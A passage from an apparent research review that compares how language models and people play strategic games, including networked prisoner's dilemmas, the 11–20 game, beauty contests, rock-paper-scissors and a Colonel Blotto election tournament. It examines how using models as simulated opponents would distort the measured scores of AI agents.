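Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared Llama 4 with imaginary players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the average human cooperation rate. In three of the four settings, the random players' distribution of individual cooperation rates was closer to the human one than Llama 4's was. The random players had the advantage of starting with the correct average, but a simulated population should still be able to reproduce differences between individuals better than they do.

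One likely reason for the uniformity is that the same model played every participant, with nearly the same instructions and information about only the last round. A student, by contrast, could hold a grudge for twenty rounds or decide at the start never to cooperate. Varying the randomness of the model's output did not widen the spread on the lattice, and short personas, such as a high-school student or a stated gender, made no material difference. The spread was also too narrow with Qwen3.

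On the uneven network, the simulated spread was almost as wide as the human one, but the variation may have come from players' positions, since they had different numbers of neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every round, the simulated spread fell to 0.089, while the human spread was wider than on the fixed network.

The simulated players also followed a different decision rule. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates after cooperating in the previous round, and q the chance after defecting. Over a long game, players switch into cooperation about as often as out of it, so the average cooperation rate c satisfies

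c(1 − p) = (1 − c)q, and therefore c = q / (1 − p + q).

On the lattice, students repeated their previous choice 64.0% of the time and simulated players 57.9%. Together with the average cooperation rates, these figures imply that students cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating (p) and 28% after defecting (q). The implied rates for simulated players were about 28% and 30%, so whether they had just cooperated made almost no difference to their next choice.

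This calculation also shows why a wrong rule can still produce a nearly correct average. The two populations differed by 23 points in how often they continued to cooperate, but by only 8 points in average cooperation. Many combinations of p and q produce nearly the same average.

The mismatch is larger when neighbours are taken into account. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely simulated players and people were to cooperate at each level of cooperation among their neighbours. On the lattice, the average error was 39 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 22 after a player had defected. After defecting, simulated players responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. An agent that tried to win back defecting neighbours by cooperating would therefore learn from these simulated players to expect the wrong response from people.

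Grujić and colleagues ran into a similar problem long before anyone used language models to simulate people. They fitted a single average rule to their human data and simulated a population in which everyone followed it. The simulation came close to the human players' final level of cooperation, but its range of earnings was much too narrow, and too few of its players almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

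### Adding players who choose at random

Some of the students may have played without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the simulated players with ones that chose at random every round. On the lattice, this brought several measures closer to the human data. The correlation in round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47, and players repeated their previous choice 63.3% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. The error in the decision rule after cooperation fell from 39 to 25 points. But the typical error in the overall cooperation level rose slightly, from 9.8 to 10.9 points, and in the reshuffled settings the random players did not bring the repetition rate closer to the human one.

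Adding more random players to the lattice improved the match further. The distribution of individual cooperation rates was closest to the human one when half of the players were random, and the overall cooperation level was closest at 60%. The match for the decision rule after cooperation kept improving up to 90%, the highest share tested.

That reflects poorly on the language model. The improvement can also be explained simply, without any player behaving like a person. Random players cooperate about half the time, which is close to how often students cooperated right after cooperating. Mixing random players with less cooperative ones also creates two groups, which widens the spread. The researchers present the random players as an exploration, not as a correction that makes the simulation human-like.

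### A closer match in one-shot games

The best evidence in favour of simulated players comes from Cera Palatsi and colleagues. They used an earlier experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games against strangers. R was always 10 and P always 5, while S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15. This gave 121 games, some prisoner's dilemmas and others with weaker conflicts or none.

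Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, cooperated 40.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.0% for people. More importantly, it tended to cooperate in the same games as people. The correlation across games was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for rational players, and its mean squared error was about a third of the equilibrium's. The other two models cooperated more than people, Mistral 7B 72.2% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 56.8%. Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium than to people's choices.

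The researchers had to refine their prompts to get this match. When they just asked Llama for its choice, the answers looked almost random. They then had it reason through the payoffs in steps, and used another model to reject answers with faulty logic. They chose among versions of these prompts by how much cooperation each produced in games where S was at least as large as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperate a great deal in those games, so this tuning probably improved the match to human data, even though the researchers did not fit the model to that data directly.

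The study matched average choices in each game, not individual people. The festival visitors fell into several types, including 30% who mainly avoided earning less than the other player and 17% who always cooperated, and the researchers did not try to reproduce these types. When both players choose at the same time and never meet again, an agent's expected score depends only on the average cooperation rate. A simulation with the right average therefore gives the right score in such a game, however uniform its players are, but not necessarily in a repeated game.

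Cera Palatsi and colleagues also simulated 320 games that the festival visitors had not played. They published in advance a plan for testing these predictions on people, but the study includes no human results for these games.

### From 1.5% to 71.5% cooperation

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. Cooperation also changed in different directions across versions, falling from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini but rising from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

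These percentages are averages over ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models also were not told to act as people, so the figures describe their default behaviour, which might change if they were given a human role.

Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against each other and against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. Another nine, which were more advanced and included Opus 4.6, faced only the fixed strategies. Many models return cooperation, so how often they cooperate depends partly on their opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Its opponents had just cooperated in 72% of the rounds counted, compared with 50% for opponents of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

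Judging by its reactions to other players, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did. The same calculation gives 68% for Opus, so the gap between them would be about 17 points instead of the reported 32. The adjustment is rough, because a cooperative player also encourages its opponents to cooperate. But it hardly affects GPT-5 Nano, which would still cooperate only about 2% of the time, so the wide range between models is real.

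The models also differed at the end of ten-round games, when they knew which round was the last. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction. The results are also harder to interpret because in some of the ten games, such as deciding whether to visit a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't crowded, selfish reasoning does not predict zero cooperation in the last round.

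An agent that defects in the last round of a standard prisoner's dilemma earns 5 points if its opponent cooperates and 1 if its opponent also defects. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 + 4c, where c is the probability that the opponent cooperates. Against people who cooperate 10 to 20% of the time, it would earn 1.4 to 1.8 points on average. At the last-round rates in Affonso's data, it would earn 3.3 against Opus 4.6 and 1.0 against Gemini 3 Pro. Using Opus as the stand-in would therefore overstate the profit from defecting, while using Gemini would understate it.

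Whether simulated people cooperate too much therefore depends on the model and the game. The same model can cooperate both more and less than people do, as Llama 4 did on the uneven network. A high cooperation rate in these games also doesn't show that a model will be accommodating in a negotiation, since Affonso found that models with high rates did not demand less when bargaining.

### What a defector would earn

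In the networked study, an agent that always defects earns 10 points from each neighbour that cooperates and nothing from the others. If neighbours cooperate at rate c, it expects 10c points per neighbour, so an error in c produces an error in its expected score. The table shows this calculation for the lattice, assuming that the agent's defections do not change how often others cooperate. The rates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano come from Affonso's other games, so those two rows only illustrate how large the error could be.

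| Counterparts | Cooperation rate | Defector's payoff per neighbour | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.8% | 3.68 | – |
| Llama 4 | 29.1% | 2.91 | −0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 7.15 | +3.47 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.15 | −3.53 |

Using Llama 4 in place of people would understate the defector's score by about a fifth. On the uneven network with reshuffled neighbours, it would instead overstate the score, giving 3.61 points compared with 3.22 for people. With Opus as the counterpart, the defector would appear to earn almost twice what it earns against people, and with GPT-5 Nano it would appear to earn almost nothing.

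If counterparts cooperated at a fixed positive rate c, none of these errors could change which strategy looks best, because always defecting would earn 10c and always cooperating would earn 7c. But most counterparts react to what the agent does. In a repeated game against a single opponent, an agent that always cooperates earns 7 times the opponent's cooperation rate after the agent cooperates, while one that always defects earns 10 times the opponent's cooperation rate after the agent defects.

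With the reaction rates that Affonso measured for Opus 4.6, constant cooperation would earn about 6.5 points per round and constant defection about 0.45. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was unusual in cooperating less often after its opponent had cooperated (14.3%) than after its opponent had defected (22.2%). Against that model, constant cooperation would earn about 1.0 point per round and constant defection 2.2. The two strategies rank in opposite orders against the two models, so if one strategy does better than the other with a group of people, one of the models would give the wrong ranking for that group.

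## Guessing games and rock-paper-scissors: how deeply and how predictably models play

In some games, a counterpart's generosity hardly matters. An agent wins by working out how far ahead the counterpart thinks, or by spotting a pattern in its moves. If simulated people reason more or less deeply than real people, the agent's score can be wrong even when the simulated people are just as cooperative as real ones.

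### The 11–20 game and levels of reasoning

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) devised a simple way to measure depth of reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The bonus takes nothing from the other player, so players have no reason to forgo it out of fairness.

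Level-k reasoning describes how people might approach this game. A level-0 player ignores the other player and asks for 20, the largest sum available. A level-1 player expects a request for 20 and asks for 19, which pays 39 if the guess is right. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and a level-3 player expects 18 and asks for 17. At each further level, the player gives up one more certain shekel for a chance at the bonus.

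Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play the game. Only 6% asked for 20 and 12% for 19, while 30% asked for 18 and 32% for 17. The other 20% asked for 16 or less and often described their choice as a guess. Hardly anyone seems to have reasoned more than three steps ahead.

In the Nash equilibrium, players randomize over requests from 15 to 20, choosing 15 or 16 half the time. The students chose those two numbers only 7% of the time. If everyone played the equilibrium mix, each request from 15 to 20 would earn 20 shekels on average, so an agent would do equally well with any of them.

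### Models that ask for 19

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight models play the game in 1,000 separate sessions each. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus almost always asked for 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet for 20. These models reasoned one step ahead or not at all, while most of the students reasoned two or three steps ahead.

GPT-3.5 was an exception. Its requests varied more than the students' did, but partly because it misunderstood the game. It sometimes asked for 12 and explained that the resulting 32 shekels was the most it could win. Models' requests can therefore vary as much as people's without reflecting the same kinds of reasoning.

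The researchers tried many ways of making the models more humanlike. They measured success with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

| Model and method | Divergence from the students |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary instructions | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, told to play as a human | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 0.50 |
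| GPT-4, instructions in Chinese | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, with access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 0.13 |
| Centaur, a model trained on data from many psychology experiments | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, trained further on the students' choices | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the students' choices | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play the game and gave the models personas based on those people's age, income, religion and other traits, but this did not make the models' answers more varied or more human either. When they instead gave the models three worked examples, the answers clustered around the numbers in the examples.

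Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a distribution of choices statistically indistinguishable from the students'. The researchers trained it on 108 choices in the published proportions, with reasons reconstructed from the paper, and then compared its choices with those same proportions. It could have passed by learning the percentages, so the result is weak evidence of how it would play a different game.

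The models also reacted differently from people when the rules changed. Arad and Rubinstein tested two variants of the game. In the cycle version, asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so undercutting further costs nothing extra. The share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless one. GPT-4 asked for 19 in all three versions, and Claude 3 Opus hardly varied its requests either. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet did change theirs, but in the costless version both asked for 19 almost every time, far more often than the students did. Gao and colleagues describe people's play as essentially unchanged in the costless version, which is inconsistent with Arad and Rubinstein's data.

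### Which request looks skilled?

An agent that asks for x receives x for certain, plus 20 if its counterpart asked for x + 1. Its expected payoff is

x + 20 × P(x + 1),

where P(x + 1) is the share of counterparts who ask for x + 1. The table applies this formula to the students and to two uniform populations, which closely match GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet as Gao and colleagues first tested them.

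| Agent's request | Students | Everyone asks for 19 | Everyone asks for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 20.2 | 19 | 39 |
| 18 | 20.4 | 38 | 18 |
| 17 | 23.0 | 17 | 17 |
| 16 | 22.4 | 16 | 16 |

The best request is 17 against the students, 18 against GPT-4 and 19 against Claude 3 Sonnet. Asking for 18 earns 21 shekels more than asking for 17 against GPT-4, but 2.6 shekels less against the students. With only 108 students, the difference in earnings between 16 and 17 is too small to trust, but the advantage of 17 over 18 is about twice its standard error.

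A uniform population also exaggerates the value of skill. The best request earns 18 shekels more than the safe choice of 20 against GPT-4, but only 3 more against the students.

Even incidental features of the simulation can change the best reply. When the instructions were in Chinese, GPT-4 nearly always asked for 20, so the best reply became 19 instead of 18. Claude 3 Sonnet switched from asking for 20 to asking for 19 between April and October 2024. The average payoff from always asking for 19 against that model would have fallen from about 39 to about 20 in those six months.

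A simulation can also be right by luck. In both variants of the game, 18 was the best request against both the students and GPT-4. Against the students, it earned 27.4 in the cycle version and 25.0 in the costless one. The best request was the same because the students had moved towards the answer GPT-4 always gave, not because GPT-4 had adapted to the new rules.

### Later tests and a mixture of levels

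Without special instructions, GPT-4o behaves much like GPT-4. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) ran it 1,000 times, and it asked for 19 in 87% of runs. They then wrote instructions for players with different levels of reasoning and searched for the mixture that best matched the students.

Unlike the fine-tuning test, their study checked the mixture on games that were not used to fit it. In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, its prediction error was 53 to 73% lower than plain GPT-4o's. The researchers also generated 883,320 variations of the game, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture assigned people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

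This is good evidence that part of the problem is that simulated players are too alike, which a designer can fix by making them reason to different depths. But each player made only one choice, so we cannot tell from the data whether a simulated player is consistent from game to game in the way a person might be. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), which uses 2,502 human choices in related games as a test, likewise notes that a single request is too little to build a profile of an individual.

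It is also hard to tell whether a low number comes from deep reasoning or from a guess. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) proposes a version with five players in a ring, where the choices at successive levels of reasoning are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. Since the numbers go up as well as down, a model can't appear to reason more deeply just by favouring low ones.

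### Beauty contests

The beauty contest is another common test of depth. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. The Nash equilibrium is zero.

People's first guesses average about 37. Frontier models guessed about 18 in a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, according to Teo. These models reasoned further than people do, whereas the models in the 11–20 game did not reason as far as people do.

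This may be partly because models have read about the beauty contest. When Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the rules of each game, 75 to 100% of their answers were correct for the beauty contest and almost none were for the 11–20 game. A model that has learned the rules from its training data may well have learned the equilibrium too. But the two sets of results come from different generations of models, which could also explain the difference.

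The winning number is about 25 in a large group of people who average 37, and 12 in a large group of models that average 18. An agent that guesses 25 would therefore do very well with people but look naive among models. An agent that guesses 12 would do very well among models, but its guess would be too low in a group of people.

### Does a model keep to one level?

Teo attributes simulated players' fixed depth of reasoning to training, during which a model picks up one level for each type of game. He tested this on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

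In the beauty contest, larger models generally guessed lower, but two of the six sizes broke the pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when heavily compressed and about 44.5 when lightly compressed, so its near-equilibrium guess was an artefact of compression. The largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time, which is 100 × (2/3)². Starting at 50 and repeatedly multiplying by 2/3 doesn't produce that number, so the model may have been ruling out impossible targets instead of predicting what other players would do.

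Teo also used a public goods game to see whether models adjust to others. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then give about 0.9 tokens fewer each round. Models of every size instead raised their contributions slightly on average. Even when the instructions pointed out the last round, the largest model kept contributing at all but one randomness setting.

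However, the largest model did respond when Teo told it the others' average contribution. For each extra token from the others, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. A much smaller model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

Teo concludes that the models can respond to others but don't revise their expectations during a game. The flat contributions are weak evidence that expectations stay fixed. If four copies of the same conditional cooperator begin by giving similar amounts, the others' contributions roughly match what each copy expected, so contributions could stay level even if every copy were updating its expectations. Human groups contain free riders, who give the others a reason to cut back. A better test would put the model in a group whose contributions fall. Teo's conclusion also may not extend to more advanced models. In Affonso's experiments,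 some of these stopped cooperating in a known last round.

### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

Repeated rock-paper-scissors more directly tests how players adjust to an opponent, because a player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared four models with 411 people from an earlier experiment. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

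The opponents were 15 simple programs. Seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and open-weight GPT OSS 120B, each played every program 20 times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall. These models found the fixed programs' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed program. The three stronger models did better than chance against the next two most complicated programs, but people and GPT OSS 120B did not. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the games went on, perhaps because it could not use the growing history.

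To find out what might explain these differences, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and repeatedly improves computer programs. It searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The researchers then compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best one.

All of these programs learned which moves had paid off and kept some record of the opponent's moves. The program for people recorded only how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs recorded how often each move followed each other move, and the GPT-5.1 program took the opponent's last two moves into account. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, a record of which move follows which predicts the next move perfectly, while a count of moves doesn't help because each one appears a third of the time.

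It is less clear that people keep such crude records. The program that models their play also stored the value of each move after every combination of the two players' previous moves, so it could learn some sequences in another way. It also describes an average player, which may hide a mix of people who track carefully and people who hardly track at all. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, not as proven accounts of how anyone decides.

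The conditions also favoured the models. Before every move, a model received a written list of all the previous rounds, while people saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. The prompt told the models to consider the opponent's strategy and choose the best move, but did not ask them to play like a person. A model told to play as a person and shown fewer past rounds might have played differently.

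### Why a strong model can make an agent look worse

Treating the eight adaptive programs as the agents under test shows how this could affect a strategic test. The two hardest programs exploited people, whose win rates fell below the one-third expected from random play, but failed to exploit Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.1. A developer who tested these programs only against the stronger models would conclude that they had no useful skill, although they had enough to beat people. This underestimate is an example of deflation. GPT OSS 120B was exploited much as people were, so testing against this weaker model would have given a more accurate impression.

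An agent with a fixed habit would also look worse against a strong model than against most people, because the model would detect the habit sooner.

A counterpart that chose its moves completely at random would make the test useless. Every strategy would average (3 + 0 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67 points per round, so an agent that was excellent at finding patterns would score the same as one that always played rock. The equilibrium mix in the 11–20 game has a similar effect, since every request from 15 to 20 earns the same amount on average against it.

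A player can be hard to exploit and still be predictable. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the model's next move a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. The model was probably predictable partly because it was playing well, since a player who has found the opponent's pattern has an obvious next move.

Using several strong models may not add much variety. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves almost as well as those of their own model, but did worse at predicting people's. Older models might have distorted scores differently. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a ten-round version in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 still did worse than people.

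### People play differently when they know they face a model

People's play can depend on who they think the opponent is, so it does not provide a single fixed standard either. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played three-person beauty contests for a prize of £3, first against one another and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

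The students' average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models. The number who chose zero rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%). Six of the eleven said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. But about 38% of the students guessed higher against the models than against people.

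The contest against the models always came after the contests against people, so some of the change may be due to practice. In one of the four sessions, the matching contest against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. Students still guessed zero about three times as often against the models, but with so few students this is only suggestive.

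Both models, early versions from 2023, guessed 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so a student who reasoned carefully and one who picked 40 at random would have received the same prize. A score based on winnings would not have shown that the students' behaviour changed.

In other cases the change could decide who wins. Suppose an agent guesses 25 in a contest against two people. If both people guess 29, as the students did on average against one another, the target is about 18 and the agent wins. If both guess 23, as they did on average against the models, the target is about 16 and the agent loses.

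Human participants in a comparison should therefore know what people will know when they meet the agent in practice. If the agent will introduce itself as an AI, participants should know that it is one. The simulated people need the same information, since the models in the networked prisoner's dilemma also played differently when told that their neighbours were human.

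## A resource-allocation tournament: how the pool of opponents changes a strategy's worth

A player in the 11–20 game picks one number out of ten. In many real contests, such as election campaigns and research races, rivals instead divide a limited budget among several targets. Game theorists study this problem with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

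In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had people and language models compete in an election version of the game. Each candidate divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the two split it if they make the same number. Whoever wins more states wins the match and gets one point, while each side gets half a point for a draw.

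No allocation is best against every opponent. A player who knew the opponent's plan could give up the opponent's strongest state and send one more trip than the opponent to each of the others. For example, the plan 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13 loses eight states to one against 5, 14, 4, 18, 0, 4, 22, 6, 14, even though the second plan leaves 13 trips unspent. In equilibrium, players therefore choose at random among many allocations. In a tournament, how well a plan does depends on what everyone else submits.

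### Three tournaments with different opponents

Dagaev and colleagues ran three round-robin tournaments, in which every strategy played every other once. The first had 205 strategies, all from people. The second had 207 from people and one each from a small set of models (23, judging by the published percentages). The third had 207 from people and 207 from 26 models.

People entered all three tournaments on one form, which told them what kind of opponents to expect and let them submit a different allocation for each tournament. The researchers recruited these volunteers through YouTube and social networks. Their median age was 23, about 80% were men and almost half were students. The prizes were signed popular-science books and, for the overall winner, lunch with the researchers.

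### People took every top-ten place

People's strategies took all of the top ten places in both mixed tournaments. This means little in the second tournament, because only a tenth of the strategies came from models. Had those been just as good as people's, they would still have missed the top ten about one time in three. In the third tournament, half of the strategies came from models, so the chance of equally good strategies all missing the top ten would have been less than one in a thousand.

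The models' average scores in the third tournament imply that people won about 65% of their matches against models, counting a draw as half a win. They won an average of only about 4.8 of the nine states per match. A small advantage in states can become a large one in matches because a 5–4 win counts as much as a 9–0 win.

The best models still did better than the average person, who won 58% of matches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 71%, xAI's Grok 4 won 70%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 won 67% and 65%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B came last with 16%. Most models contributed between five and ten strategies, so small differences between them may be chance, but the 55-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B is not. Testing an agent only against Llama 3.1 8B would probably overstate how well it does against people, and testing it only against Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably understate it.

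The model strategies were also a selected group, because the researchers discarded allocations that broke the rules, such as those using more than 100 trips, and drew replacements from randomly chosen models. Models that produced more invalid allocations tended to rank lower, so this screening probably made the pool of models somewhat stronger.

### Equal splits and familiar numbers

The simplest plan is to send 11 trips to each of the nine states, and perhaps a twelfth to one of them. In the third tournament, about 55% of the models' strategies had at most one state with more than 11 trips, compared with about 9% of people's. Some of those model strategies were not even splits, because if all of them had been, at least 48% of all the numbers the models submitted would have ended in 1, and only 42.9% did. For people, the share was 18.5%.

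Dagaev and colleagues report that 84.8% of the models' numbers across the whole tournament ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61.4% of people's. They call the models' play stereotyped and attribute it to ready-made templates that the models did not adapt enough to their opponents.

People prefer such numbers too. In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein had 4,605 students and 1,928 newspaper readers divide 120 troops among six battlefields. About three-quarters of the numbers they chose ended in 0, 1 or 2, and most of those ended in 0 because an equal share was 20. About 11% of participants chose the exact equal split. The number of models that stayed close to an equal split is therefore better evidence that the models were too uniform than the digits they used.

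### Four allocations in all three tournaments

Four allocations finished in the top ten in all three tournaments. Tournaments with more entrants have more matches, so the table gives each allocation's points as a share of the matches it played. X and Y are the two that finished highest in the third tournament.

| Allocation | People only | 23 model strategies added | Half people, half models |
|---|---|---|---|
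| X: 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13 | 81.4% | 81.7% | 84.7% |
| Y: 2, 16, 1, 17, 23, 16, 2, 22, 1 | 76.7% | 75.3% | 85.0% |
| 2, 1, 16, 21, 2, 21, 15, 21, 1 | 73.3% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| 1, 18, 22, 2, 2, 16, 22, 15, 2 | 72.1% | 72.9% | 83.2% |

X won the tournament among people, almost five points ahead of Y, but Y finished slightly ahead of X in the evenly mixed tournament. X and Y draw when they play each other, with each winning four states and both sending 17 trips to the fourth state, so their head-to-head match does not explain the reversal.

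If people's strategies had been equally hard to beat in both tournaments, these figures would imply that X beat about 88% of the model strategies and Y about 93%. One possible reason for the gap is that two of X's five strong states hold only 13 trips, so an opponent can take them with 14, while Y's weakest strong state holds 16.

The reversal is fragile. In the third tournament, Y finished one point ahead of X after 413 matches each. Some people had also changed their allocations between tournaments, so the models were not the only difference, and a few revised human entries could have decided the order. In the second tournament, Y had fallen further behind X, and the same calculation gives Y only about 63% of the matches against the 23 model strategies there.

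The evidence that X's lead shrank is more convincing. Among people, X led the other three allocations by 5 to 9 points. In the evenly mixed tournament, all four were within 2 points of one another. A developer using that tournament to choose among them would have had little reason to prefer X, although it was clearly the best of the four against the people in the first tournament.

### Near-equal allocations gain and concentrated ones lose

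Dagaev and colleagues also sorted strategies by how many states received more than 11 trips. They treat this number as a sign of level-k reasoning, on the theory that a player who expects equal splits gives up one state to strengthen the other eight, a player who expects opponents to give up one state gives up two, and so on. The table shows the average number of states, out of nine, that people's strategies won per match.

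| States with more than 11 trips | People only | 23 model strategies added | Half people, half models | People's strategies in the third tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.36 | 4.63 | 5.62 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 | 12 |
| 6 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 5.20 | 19 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 | 100 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 | 34 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 18 |

Among people, strategies with four strong states won the most states on average, and the average fell with each additional strong state up to eight. In the evenly mixed tournament, the order of these five groups completely reversed, so the near-equal allocations with eight strong states came first.

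For example, a near-equal allocation that sends 12 trips to each of the first eight states and 4 to the last beats an equal split of 11 trips everywhere by eight states to one. It loses to X 5–4, winning only the four states where X has 4, 3, 3 and 5 trips. A concentrated allocation that sends 25 trips to each of four states and none to the others loses to an equal split 5–4, because it wins only those four states.

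Only three people used eight strong states in the first tournament and only three in the third, so their averages could easily reflect a few unusual entries. But 12 model strategies also used eight strong states in the third tournament, and they won almost as many, 5.53 on average.

The size of the change also fits the explanation that the models caused it. If a share m of a strategy's opponents are models, its average score is

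V(mixed) = (1 − m) × V(people) + m × V(models).

The change from the human-only score should therefore be proportional to m. For near-equal allocations with eight strong states, the average score rose by 0.27 when models were a tenth of the opponents and by 1.26 when they were half. This is close to the predicted five-to-one ratio. The formula implies that these allocations would win about 6.9 states against models alone, compared with 4.4 against people. Allocations with four strong states would win about 4.3 against models alone, compared with about 4.8 against people.

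The formula also shows that adding people to a pool of simulated opponents reduces the error in a strategy's score but does not remove it. With equal numbers of people and models, half of the score gap remains.

### Winning more states without winning more matches

A strategy that wins more states doesn't necessarily win more matches, and the tournaments ranked strategies by matches. Against an equal split, X wins only 5–4 while the near-equal allocation wins 8–1, but both get one point. Suppose half of an agent's opponents play the equal split and half play X. The near-equal allocation wins an average of six states but only half of its matches. X wins an average of 4.75 states, but it earns 75% of the available points because it beats the equal split and draws with copies of itself.

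The real results fit this pattern. In both mixed tournaments, all ten leading strategies had exactly five strong states, just enough for a majority, as did nine of the ten leaders among people. Changing the opponents reversed the groups' ranking by states won, but the same kind of allocation still finished at the top.

Dagaev and colleagues also regressed people's points on their type of allocation, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Allocations with five strong states earned 34 to 44 points more than those with one. Allocations with six, seven or eight strong states had no clear advantage over those with one in any of the tournaments, even after the models joined.

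However, the regression probably used the contest's prize points, not match points. Its coefficients imply an average of about 24 points, which is close to the average of 27 prize points per entrant but far below the 102 match points that an average strategy earned in the first tournament. Only the top 100 strategies in each tournament received prize points, so a near-equal allocation that climbed from 350th place to 150th would still have received none. The regression is evidence that near-equal allocations did not become leading strategies, but we can't tell from it whether they won more matches than before.

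The choice of score therefore matters as much as the choice of opponents when testing an AI system. If a developer selected agents by how many states they won against these models, the selected agents would favour near-equal allocations, which won fewer states against people than allocations with four to seven strong states. Selecting agents by matches won would make this mistake less likely.

### Models that were playing to win

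The researchers told each model to score as many points as possible and described the mix of people and models it would face, but did not ask it to imitate a person. The tournament therefore measures how the models compete, and the distortion might be larger or smaller with simulated people. Telling the models to play as humans would not necessarily have helped, since GPT-4 made the same choice in the 11–20 game with or without that instruction.

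Other prompts could also make the models less stereotyped. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found that an older model, Llama 2 70B, chose easily exploited strategies in Colonel Blotto and other games when they only asked it for a move. They got better strategies by having it respond to its own earlier ones, testing the responses in simulated matches and repeating the process. But this procedure selects for strong play, so a model could go from being easier to beat than people to being harder to beat without ever playing like a person.

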